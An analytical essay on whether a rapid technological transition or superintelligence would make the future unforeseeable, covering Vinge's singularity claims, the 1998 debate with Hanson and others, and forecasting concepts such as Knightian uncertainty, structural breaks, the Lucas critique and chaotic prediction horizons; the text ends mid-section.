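# Whether a rapid transition would make the future unforeseeable

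## Where the claim comes from and how it was qualified

A technological singularity, in the loosest sense, is a rapid transition: a change in how a civilisation works that takes far less time than earlier changes of the same size. Some writers add that nobody can predict, from present knowledge and experience, what would follow. This unforeseeability claim is separate from the questions of whether the transition will happen and whether it would be good or bad. Most versions of the claim assume superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, but some assume only very fast change. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, gave the claim its best-known form between 1983 and 1995. In 1998 a group of critics challenged the claim, and he qualified it somewhat.

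### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

The word "singularity" in this sense comes from a conversation with John von Neumann, which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled in a tribute to his late friend. They discussed the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which Ulam wrote gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. This second-hand account is only one sentence long. When Ulam (1957) sent a first draft of the tribute to J. Robert Oppenheimer, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study, he warned that he had written it in haste and had not corrected it.

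The sentence is also about human affairs, not forecasting. Someone could accept that life would stop going on as before and still predict a good deal about what replaced it. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge took von Neumann to mean that progress would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable. That reading may be right, but Ulam's wording isn't enough to confirm it.

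The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in his 1965 essay "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

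Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, offered a toy calculation of how such a loop accelerates without limit. It appears in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a mailing-list debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Suppose computers double in speed every two years while people design them, and that machines as capable as their designers then take over the work. After the first doubling, the machines think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so the formula gives an infinite speed after four years.

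Nobody in the debate expected an infinitely fast computer. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the sum to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible course of events. The infinity marks a date by which the formula must have stopped describing real machines, because something it leaves out (heat, money, the supply of chips) will have limited their speed, but it doesn't show what will happen on that date.

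### Vinge's version

Vinge began publishing science fiction in 1965 and taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Vinge, Vernor*. By his own account, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His first published writing on the idea was a short opinion piece in the magazine Omni in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

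The Omni piece makes the claim in nearly its strongest form. Vinge wrote that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", with the world passing far beyond human understanding. He presented this partly as a problem for fellow novelists, who now needed a nuclear war in any story set more than a century ahead, to slow progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

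Ten years later, Vinge (1993) added an argument to the image in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He listed four ways in which technology might produce minds greater than human: computers might "wake up", large networks and their users might do so together, people might join so closely with machines that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years from now.

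Vinge expected a break with the past because machines would speed up problem-solving. Animals, he argued, mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the world itself. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such trials faster still would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He called the event a singularity because "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The phrase is "our old models" in *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly altered version for Whole Earth Review. He wrote that he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or a day after the event, chiefly the rise of humankind.

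Vinge also distinguished his view from those of both predecessors. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he saw superhuman minds as the essence of the singularity. Without them, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. In his view, Good had recognized that machine intelligence could run away but had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool.

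Vinge's claim of unforeseeability covers only what lies beyond the transition. He was quite willing to forecast the approach to it. He expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work, true technological unemployment to arrive, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever more quickly.

Vinge worded the claim most strongly in an interview with Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, which the magazine printed in 1995. Elon University keeps the interview in a database of old predictions. Vinge called his vision very narrow. He said that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is a small leap to machines smarter than any human, and that the word "singularity" fits because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

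That is a stronger claim than the one in the NASA paper. A discarded model can be replaced with a different one, but no replacement will help if the future is completely unknowable.

### The borrowed physics

Both claims use the word "singularity", and its original meaning helps to distinguish them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where some regular behaviour fails. When a ball drops onto a hard floor, for example, one smooth formula gives its velocity until the bounce, and a different formula is needed for the way up. In the simple textbook picture, the velocity changes sign at the bounce, but nothing becomes infinite. Vinge (2005), in slides for a conference talk, gave this mathematical sense as one source of his term and noted that nothing need become infinite. He described the sense in physics as a place where the rules profoundly change.

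The standard example of a singularity in physics is the centre of a black hole, where general relativity gives an infinite density. Physicists mostly take that as a defect in the theory. The encyclopedia article *Gravitational singularity* says that nobody expects the classical theory to be accurate under such conditions, and that a quantum description is probably necessary. So a singularity is a place where a particular model fails, and a better model may describe what happens there.

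An event horizon, by contrast, is the boundary around a black hole from inside which no light gets out, so an observer who stays outside can never see past it. This limit depends on the observer's position, since someone who falls in crosses the horizon. A physicist outside can still use general relativity to calculate what a falling probe would meet beyond the horizon, at least until the probe nears the centre, though she could never check the answer. Taken literally, then, neither image supports "completely unknowable", because a better theory could explain what happens at a singularity, and physicists can already make calculations about what lies beyond a horizon.

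Vinge's sentence in Omni conflates the two, since it names the centre of the black hole and calls it impenetrable. The NASA paper mentions neither black holes nor event horizons, as a commenter on the forum post *FAI FAQ draft* pointed out.

The choice of image came up again in the 1998 debate, when Michael Lorrey, a member of the mailing list, argued that the singularity is just the horizon of anybody's vision of the future, and that it recedes as people get smarter. Vinge agreed, in one of the posts from Finney and colleagues, that "horizon" was the better image for a person who became greater than human. He kept "singularity" for two reasons. "Horizon" suggested the technical horizons of the past, which people had coped with through ordinary flexibility. It also suggested that the same person crosses the horizon and arrives on the other side, which he doubted. An embryo turns into a child,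 but he found it odd to describe this as the embryo moving on to better things.

### Nine meanings and three schools

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg wrote that the term "singularity" had acquired an unfortunately large number of meanings, and he listed nine.

| Meaning | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change along with it |
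| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Minds well beyond the human level come into existence |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence puts the future beyond prediction |
| F. Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for example from humans to posthumans |
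| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays more and more but becomes unstable, until a crisis changes the dynamics |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and this is the moment when it stops speeding up |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in a finite time |

Only meaning E includes a limit on prediction in its definition. Some of the others imply that the future is partly predictable. For example, a person who believes in the S-shaped curve of meaning H thinks she knows the general shape of what comes next. Sandberg remarked that few people, if any, find meaning I plausible, and that Vinge's 1993 essay mixes several of the nine meanings.

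In his wording of meaning E, rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence makes the future "impossible to predict from our current limited knowledge and experience". These are two different causes, and either could occur without the other. Vinge's 1993 paper describes a case of each. What Vinge called weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast. A forecaster could in principle follow every step such a mind took, but would fall further behind each day. Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed, would reach even one human insight after a thousand years of experience. If a strongly superhuman mind arrived slowly, over several decades, the forecaster would have plenty of time but might still not follow its reasoning. Evidence about the pace of change therefore bears on the first cause but has little bearing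 on the second.

(Forecasters use the phrase "prediction horizon" for something more modest and easier to measure, namely how far ahead their forecasts of a stated question still beat a stated baseline. In that sense every subject has one.)

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the same material into three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, observes that people expect about as much change as they have lived through, while technology builds on itself and speeds up. In its strong form, the school holds that progress follows smooth curves, so one can date the arrival of new technologies with fair precision. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will be stranger than most science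 fiction. The strong version adds that one must be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future beyond it is absolutely unpredictable. The intelligence-explosion school, which is Good's and Yudkowsky's own, starts from the feedback loop. Its strong version claims that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until minds far above the human level appear.

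Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another, while the three strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, extending the historical curve of computer speed past the first smarter-than-human machine to describe the year 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, under which no such prediction is possible. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because progress should outpace the old curve once machines are driving it. The strong event-horizon and intelligence-explosion claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. Anyone who confidently asserts that the ascent will be fast and will end in superintelligence is predicting what happens after machines pass the human level, and so cannot also hold that this period is absolutely unpredictable.

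A person can't consistently hold the dramatic versions of all the schools' claims. Someone who says that computers will reach a certain speed by a certain date, and that nobody can know anything after that, is combining claims from two different schools. The core claims, that the future will be fast and strange, are safer to combine, but they don't rule out prediction.

### The 1998 exchange

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson explained that talk about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it properly, so he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, though Good did not, and Vinge replied to them. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone could debate it on a mailing list.

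Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, separated three claims that the word "singularity" had been covering: verticality (an extremely steep rise in the speed of technological progress), superintelligence, and unpredictability. He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, people should say that no singularity had happened or that one had happened and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. He thought the question was purely verbal but worth settling so that people did not talk past one another.

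Bostrom described how rapid progress could occur without superintelligence. He supposed that engineers might develop mature nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) first. Progress would then be very fast by present standards, but designing complicated machines would still be hard, and he would not call the result a singularity. Vinge agreed, and added that he considered verticality only a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

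Bostrom doubted unpredictability even if the other two claims held. Unpredictability means that people cannot know what the world will be like after the transition, which he pointed out is a much stronger claim than that they know little about it now. If it were true, trying to make the transition go well would be pointless, since nobody could anticipate the results of any present action.

Hanson objected to the picture of a wall. He allowed that new kinds of minds might thicken the fog that always lies over the future, but he saw no sharp line beyond which nothing could be foreseen. Fog should make forecasts less accurate gradually and unevenly, since near and large things stay visible longer than far and small ones, whereas a wall should reduce accuracy to nothing on every question at the same date. Hanson also rejected Vinge's comparison of humans facing posthumans to goldfish facing humans,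 arguing that goldfish lack abstract thought altogether. Finally, he complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept a great many clever people from thinking past a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way.

In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence seems a plausible outcome if technical progress continues, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He thought this mild form was "still very credible". He had no "killer argument" for the strong form, only an intuition, which he kept. He also said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He described a superhuman whose self-aware part was no deeper than a person's. It differed mainly in having extraordinarily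 good intuition, which came from a vast amount of coordination beneath its awareness.

Vinge had also softened the metaphor. He told Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had quoted the phrase "prediction horizon", that this was part of what he had wanted to convey. He explained it as a place "where a smooth simple model fails and some more complicated description is necessary", which limits the claim to simple models. Despite his intuition, he kept speculating about superhumans. He wrote that this was fun, and that it would be a matter of life and death if the transition turned out to be gradual.

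Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post of 7 September, wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. He found the milder phrase hard to object to, but he questioned the timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that descendants a billion years away might be very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a change of that order within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson took Vinge's reasoning to be that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that over the last century computers had become vastly faster without much increase in the rate of progress.

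Hal Finney, another participant, answered that there might not yet have been enough computing power to make a difference. Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept growing at their current rate, output would double perhaps every two years, which might still be too slow for what Vinge had in mind. Max More, a philosopher who had written one of the thirteen comments, added that very fast minds would still have to wait for experiments to finish. He expected swift improvement without a radical break. Vinge still guessed that the transition would be extremely fast, but said he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

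On 16 September Vinge ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, which he called a foolish bet. He put a very abrupt transition first. He put no singularity at all second, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of their own software. Hanson then gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He said he had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to focus a discussion, but that it seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do.

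That verdict is a little harsh, since Vinge had conceded something definite, but it is right that the concession was weak, because "less understandable" is a comparison and Vinge gave no measure for it. The slides from 2005 still make a comparison, describing what lies beyond as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", though the word "intrinsically" brings it closer to the old claim. He did not say how much less, or about which questions. Damien Sullivan, another of the commenters, thought the present already met this mild standard. He wrote that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 and that companies already produce things no one mind could grasp, so as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the singularity had either happened already or was under way.

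## Uncertain details and a break in predictability

In 1998 Vinge settled for calling the world beyond the transition "less understandable", but he did not say what a forecaster would lack. The forecaster might lack only details, like insurers who sell fire policies at a profit because they know roughly how many houses will burn down next year, though not which ones. At the other extreme, a person might receive a true account of the year 2100 and be unable to understand it. People call both cases unforeseeable, along with several between them.

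The table lists six claims, from mildest to most severe. An outcome space is the set of possible outcomes to which a forecaster assigns probabilities.

| Claim | What it amounts to | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown details | The forecaster knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but not which one will happen | The next number at roulette | Someone regularly picks the winning number, or the numbers stop matching the odds |
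| Unknown probabilities | She can list the outcomes but has no sound basis for the odds | The price of copper in twenty years | Over many similar questions, events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time |
| Structural break | The process that generates events changes, so a model fitted to the past stops working | A country's exports when a financial crisis begins | The old model forecasts as well after the transition as before it |
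| Incomplete outcome space | What happens was never on her list | Nuclear weapons, for someone forecasting warfare in 1800 | The outcome turns up on a list she wrote beforehand |
| Unpredictable in principle | No information that exists beforehand would improve the forecast | The moment when one particular radioactive atom decays, on the usual reading of quantum mechanics | Someone finds information that does improve it |
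| Incomprehensible even when described | People could not follow a true account of the outcome | A mortgage, explained to a dog | People study the account and then correctly answer new questions about it |

Establishing one of these claims doesn't establish the next. In particular, neither understanding nor prediction guarantees the other. A gambler can understand a fair die completely and still not know how it will land. A dog can predict that its owner will come home at six without any idea of what an office is. So a writer who shows that a transition would break the old models must argue separately that nobody could have listed the result, or that nobody could understand it.

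### Probabilities that nobody can calculate

The distinction between unknown details and unknown probabilities goes back to the American economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which described three sources of probability. People can calculate some probabilities from general principles, as with dice, and get others by counting past cases, as with fires and deaths. The rest are estimates, which people make when they have no valid way to group the case with others like it. Knight's example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer does some calculations and reaches a judgment, but there are no identical cases from which to work out how often that judgment would be wrong.

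Knight called the measurable kind "risk" and the unmeasurable kind "uncertainty". In practice, a business can pool risks but not uncertainties. An insurer with ten thousand similar houses can treat fires as a regular cost, but the manufacturer has no similar decisions to pool with its own. The first arrival of minds greater than human would also have no earlier cases to count.

Knight did not make the boundary absolute. He wrote that nothing in experience is entirely unique, so a person can always form a class of similar cases "if the bars are let down". For example, someone could look up what share of past factory extensions paid off, though Knight doubted that any manufacturer would act on the figure. He also observed that people facing a single decision treat their own opinion as a probability, and that in one isolated case they act the same whether or not the odds are measurable. Under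 uncertainty in his sense, people can therefore still state a number, but they have no assurance that it matches a frequency.

John Maynard Keynes (1937) drew a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment*. He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, that life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and that even the weather is only moderately so. His examples of uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He thought there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability on such matters.

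Keynes could nevertheless name the things he did not know. He published the article in February 1937, and war began in September 1939. A householder who accepted his argument would have had no figure for the chance of war, but she could still have thought about where to build a shelter. Someone who cannot imagine what is coming has much less to plan with.

Keynes also wrote that people cope with uncertainty by assuming that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience warrants, taking current prices to sum up future prospects correctly, and copying everyone else. He thought judgments formed this way were liable to change suddenly and violently. If he was right, some of the foresight that a rapid transition would seem to destroy never existed, because people had only agreed to act as though the future would resemble the present.

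In the 1998 debate, Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote one of the thirteen comments on Vinge, proposed a much more forgiving standard. He took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and argued that forecasters need only assign unequal probabilities to different possible futures, without being certain of any. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would. Nielsen therefore found it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions about a world run by superhuman machines, since even excluding some possibilities would be a start.

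That is a fair reply to "completely unknowable", but it sets a very weak test for predictability. Whether outcomes are equally likely depends on how the forecaster divides them up. When someone throws two fair dice, all 36 pairs of faces are equally likely, but a total of seven is six times as likely as a total of two. The thrower can therefore predict the total, in Nielsen's sense, but not the pair. Almost any question passes the test if it is phrased suitably, so passing it doesn't show that a forecast is good enough to act on.

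### The formal definition

Forecasting theory has a stricter standard, which measures how much the forecaster's information helps. Hendry and Mizon (2014), in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, call a quantity ε intrinsically unpredictable over a period T, relative to an information set I, if

D(ε_t | I_{t−1}) = D(ε_t) for every t in T.

Here D is the probability distribution of ε, the vertical bar means "given", and I_{t−1} is everything the forecaster knows just before time t, including all past values of ε. The equation holds when that information doesn't change the distribution. For example, after a fair die lands on six four times in a row, the chance of another six is still one in six. If the equation fails, the information helps somewhat with forecasting. When it helps to forecast the average, it also reduces the variance, so the forecaster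 can give a narrower range.

This definition and Nielsen's can give different results. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 90% of the time and each toss is independent of the others. Nielsen would count the next toss as predictable because heads is far more likely than tails. On the formal definition it is unpredictable, because a person who already knows the bias learns nothing about it from the earlier tosses. An event can therefore be unpredictable in the formal sense even when its odds are known. Casinos, for example, make money from games that are unpredictable in this sense because they know the odds.

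In the definition, ε stands for a particular question, and the information is what a particular forecaster has on a particular date. A claim that the future is unforeseeable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the question, the forecaster, and the date, which are often left out.

Knight's example of an urn shows how a forecast depends on what the forecaster knows. One man knows only that the urn holds red and black balls, while another knows that it holds three red balls for every black one. The first has to bet as if the chances were even, and the second would give three to one on red. The definition of the prediction horizon that Sandberg listed specifies whose knowledge is meant, "our current limited knowledge and experience", but Vinge's "completely unknowable" doesn't mention a forecaster.

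The date of a forecast matters because forecasters have more information as time passes. A forecast for 2050 made in 2049 can draw on almost everything that has happened before 2050. Forecasters might find it impossible to predict what follows a transition when it is twenty years away, but fairly easy when they are in the middle of it.

Hendry and Mizon note that over the past few centuries the average age at death has risen from about 40 to about 80, and real incomes per head have grown six- to eightfold. Today's ordinary lifespans and incomes would have been extremely improbable under the distributions of the Middle Ages. They also note that in rich countries the average age at death has risen at a remarkably constant rate since around 1860, apart from the First World War and the influenza epidemic that followed. The gain is about two days every week, or some 43 years over 150 years. A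 forecaster who extrapolated it would have done very well, although assuming a fixed lifespan would have produced a large error by the end of the period.

### Rare draws and shifted distributions

Hendry and Mizon distinguish two ways a process can fit a forecaster's model for years and then surprise her. The Oxford Martin School, a research centre at the University of Oxford, illustrates both with dice. Three sixes in a row should come up once in 216 tries, which is ordinary, or "intrinsic", unpredictability. Ten sixes in a row should come up about once in 60 million tries. If a billion people played dice every day, somebody would probably see it happen, but nobody could predict who or when. Hendry and Mizon call this "instance unpredictability". The distribution hasn't changed, and it includes a small chance of an extreme outcome.

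Now suppose a cheat uses a hidden magnet to make sixes more likely on his own rolls and switches it off for his opponent's. The opponent's calculations are correct for a fair die, but they no longer describe the game. This is extrinsic unpredictability, in which the distribution itself shifts at a time and in a way the forecaster did not expect. A structural break is such a shift.

The two call for different responses, because people can sometimes estimate how often extreme events occur. Hendry and Mizon cite a count by the economist Robert Barro, who found 84 occasions in about 150 years when consumption per head fell by more than 10% in one of 21 countries. This works out at one such disaster per country every 37 years or so. A government can't tell when the next one will come, but it can hold reserves in proportion to the risk, so long as the frequency stays the same. (Hendry and Mizon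 note that it fell markedly after the Second World War.)

Later results usually show whether a surprise was a rare outcome of the same process or the result of a change in the process. Chebyshev's inequality states that for any distribution with a finite mean and standard deviation, the chance of landing at least s standard deviations from the mean is no more than 1/s². A surprise of ten standard deviations therefore has a chance of at most 1 in 100, and two independent ones have a chance of at most 1 in 10,000. After a shift in the mean, however, results that were once extreme keep occurring because they are normal for the new distribution. Hendry and Mizon write that "flocks" of black swans are improbable, so a run of extreme results is good evidence that the process has changed.

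A shift also harms forecasts differently from a lack of information. Hendry and Mizon prove that while a process stays the same, a forecaster with less information makes less accurate forecasts, but they are still right on average. Once the distribution shifts, this is no longer guaranteed. If the mean moves from μ_t to μ_{t+1}, her expectation is still centred on the old mean, so she will be wrong on average by the difference between them. Normally, a person's best guess today is also her best guess of what she will think tomorrow, but after a shift even this familiar rule of rational forecasting may not hold.

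These two kinds of damage correspond fairly well to different views in the 1998 debate. Hanson's fog is a loss of information, which makes an honest forecaster widen her range. A structural break can leave her range narrow and in the wrong place without making her any less confident.

The future may not stay unforeseeable for long, though. Hendry and Mizon fitted a standard model to Japan's monthly exports from 2000 to June 2008 and used it to forecast each of the next 36 months from the data up to the month before. Exports collapsed in the financial crisis and later recovered, and the model's forecasts were too high during the fall and too low during the recovery. A cruder rule, which took the latest year-on-year change and added 95% of its most recent movement, overshot at the turning points but had a typical error about a fifth smaller (0.098 against 0.124). Neither method predicted the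 collapse, and the cruder rule did better only because it adjusted faster once the collapse was in the data.

Hendry and Mizon argue that it "cannot be logically impossible to foresee some shifts". If a relationship between a few variables breaks down, something left out of it must have changed, and a person who knew about that change in time could have anticipated the break. They admit that this may be very difficult. For example, economists know that the price of oil affects inflation, but this helps them forecast inflation only if they can forecast the price of oil, which is at least as hard. The argument assumes that some larger description of the economy stays constant through the break. Someone who believed that a transition would change everything at once could reject that assumption, but would then need a reason for thinking that nothing stays constant.

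### People who adapt to the forecast

In economics the best-known account of why fitted models break down comes from Robert Lucas, and his objection is now called the Lucas critique. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, began with the way economists of his day tested policies. They wrote the next state of the economy as

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, e_t),

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the government's policies, e is a random shock, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, they put different values of x into the equation and left θ alone.

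Lucas objected that θ summarises people's behaviour, which depends partly on what they expect the government to do. If the policy changes, people will eventually change their decisions, and θ will change too. He concluded that simulations that hold θ fixed are useless for comparing policies.

One of Lucas's examples uses Milton Friedman's theory that households spend a fixed share of the income they expect to last and don't respond to income they regard as temporary. Suppose that the share is 0.9, and that lasting differences account for nine-tenths of the variation in people's incomes. An economist comparing spending with income would estimate that people spend 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of each extra pound. If the government then began making erratic one-off payments, until temporary changes accounted for half the variation, the same comparison would give 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. (The numbers are made up,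 but the formula is the one Lucas used.) The estimate would fall by almost half even though people's spending habits hadn't changed.

Lucas's critique undermines the argument that we can extrapolate present trends through a rapid transition because the models used to do so have a good record. Lucas granted that economic models were good at short-term forecasts, but forecasters achieved this partly by continually re-estimating their equations and adjusting them after a run of errors in the same direction. He showed that if a model's parameters, θ, drift by a small random step each period, short-term errors can be small even while uncertainty about the long run is infinite. Success at predicting the next quarter is then no evidence of an ability to predict what happens decades later, under different policies.

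However, the critique does not support the strong claim. In the spending example, anyone who understands how people decide and knows about the new payments can predict that the old equation will fail, and can work out the figure of 0.45 before it appears in any data. This is much harder in a real economy, because nobody knows people's decision rules so exactly. Lucas also acknowledged that some drift has other causes, and suggested that a random walk probably describes the effects of technological change well. That may be reasonable for technology that advances in many small steps, but a rapid transition would be one very large step.

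### A jump in growth

A numerical example shows the difference between failing to predict a break and being unable to allow for one. Suppose an economy grows at 3% a year on average, with independent random shocks each year that have a standard deviation of one percentage point. In logarithms, yearly growth adds instead of multiplying, so the log of output rises by an average of 0.03 a year, or 0.30 in ten years. The shocks partly cancel out, so their combined standard deviation after ten years is 0.01 × √10, or about 0.032. A 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, from about 0.238 to 0.362. Converting the band back from logs, the forecaster expects the economy to be between 1.27 and 1.44 times its original size.

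After the third year, growth jumps to 30% a year. Total log growth is now 3 × 0.03 + 7 × 0.30 = 2.19, so the economy ends up about 8.9 times its original size. (These rates are continuously compounded. Annual compounding gives about 6.9 times, which doesn't change the argument.) The log total is some 60 standard deviations from the centre of the band. The whole error of 1.89 comes from the mean being 0.27 a year higher for seven years, since the forecaster's arithmetic and her estimate of the shocks were both right.

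She would find out quickly. Growth in the fourth year is 27 standard deviations above the old average, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of such a result under the old process is at most 1 in 729. After a second such year, the chance of both results is at most 1 in about 530,000. If she then adopts the new growth rate, and it stays steady, her forecasts for the last five years will be as good as her earlier ones.

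She could also have allowed for the jump from the start. Suppose she had thought there was a 2% chance each year that growth would move to the higher rate. The chance of ten years without a jump is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of a jump. She would then have forecast that the economy would most likely be 1.27 to 1.44 times as large, much as before, but with an 18% chance that it would be anywhere from about 1.8 times as large, if the jump came at the start of the final year, to about 20 times, if it came immediately. Her 95% range would have stretched from about 1.27 to about 16.

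That forecast is vague, but it includes what happened, and a pension fund or a finance ministry could use it. She can state the odds of a shift even though she can't foresee its date, so in Hendry and Mizon's terms she has turned an extrinsic shift into something more like instance unpredictability. Evidence that a transition would be a structural break therefore isn't enough to show that its outcome is unforeseeable.

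The weak point is the 2%. At 1% a year, the chance of a jump within ten years is just under 10%, and at 5% it is 40%. History contains very few jumps of this size, such as industrialization, so her figure is closer to one of Knight's estimates than to an insurer's. The size of the jump is also a guess, so she has replaced a precise but wrong forecast with a loose one that depends on two numbers she cannot check.

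A theory can sometimes supply part of what the record lacks. Sandberg describes a model by Taagepera in which population, technology and natural resources affect one another. Population grows faster and faster until it reaches one of several limits. If resources run short before people learn to recycle, population levels off and probably falls. If they learn to recycle first, the rapid growth continues until it reaches another limit. The model is too simple for its details to be trusted over centuries, but it shows that a forecaster can expect a break and predict what would follow from each way it might go.

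### Beyond a structural break

All of this assumed that the forecaster had thought of a jump in growth. If she hadn't, she could not have assigned it a yearly probability. Knight ended his list of the kinds of uncertainty that affect conduct with occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment, but he did not develop the point. The formal definition of unpredictability doesn't cover such occurrences either, because it compares two distributions over the same outcome space, and an outcome that nobody has conceived of is missing from both. A forecaster can reserve some probability for "something not on this list", but she can't work out from that what to prepare for.

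Unpredictability in principle is different, because everyone may have listed the outcome as a possibility. Formally, the equation must hold even for someone who knows everything that can be known beforehand. The standard example is a radioactive atom. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, no measurement can reveal when a given carbon-14 atom will decay. Yet about half the atoms in any sizeable sample will decay within roughly 5,700 years, and archaeologists use this fact to date bones. Events that are individually unpredictable, even in principle, can therefore be predicted very accurately in large numbers.

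The claim that the future as a whole would be unforeseeable has to hold for every question that anyone might care about. An entry on the forum LessWrong describes a view of this kind, under which the results of superintelligence would be unpredictable in a way "qualitatively different" from those of other technologies. A single kind of question that forecasters answered reliably before the transition would refute such a broad claim, though they might still be unable to answer most other questions.

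In 1998 Bostrom accepted some incomprehensibility but still expected to predict a good deal, because prediction does not require full understanding. In his example, people know that posthumans will arrange the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible. They might still be unable to work out what physical arrangement would achieve this, or to imagine what the pleasure would feel like, but he thought they could make useful predictions about much of the posthumans' behaviour.

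Vinge's phrases belong in several rows of the table. He described a structural break in 1993, when he wrote that "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and again in 1998, when he spoke of a simple model giving way to a more complicated description. His comparison with a dog's mind and his milder phrase "less understandable" are about incomprehensibility. "Intrinsically less knowable", from 2005, leans towards unpredictability in principle. Only "completely unknowable", from the interview printed in 1995, covers every question and every forecaster.

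Vinge's 1993 argument about faster "what if" trials supports the claim of a structural break, because it implies that past rates of human progress would be a poor guide to progress afterwards. It gives no reason to think that every new forecasting model would fail too.

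## How fast change shortens foresight

Vinge's argument about "what if" trials is about speed, and speed can shorten foresight in a simple way. Suppose a forecaster's predictions beat a baseline only until a fixed amount of change has occurred, say three doublings of the economy. If the economy doubles every 20 years, her prediction horizon is 60 years. If it doubles every month, the same skill gives her a horizon of three months.

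This argument assumes that foresight runs out after a certain amount of change, however long that takes. That is plausible for questions about whatever is speeding up, such as which industries will be largest, but plainly false for some others. Astronomers would still know the dates of eclipses in the 2040s, and a girl born this year would still turn eighteen in 2044. The argument therefore applies only to questions that depend on the fast process, and anyone who uses it has to specify them.

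### Small errors that grow

A more exact version comes from the study of weather. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz used the term "butterfly effect" for the way tiny differences in a starting state can lead to vastly different outcomes. In such a system, an error δ in measuring today's state grows by a factor of about e^(λT) over a time T. The growth rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, which happens after a time of

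horizon = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea of a "horizon of predictability" to Lighthill, who in 1986 apologised for misleading the educated public about the determinism of systems that obey Newton's laws.

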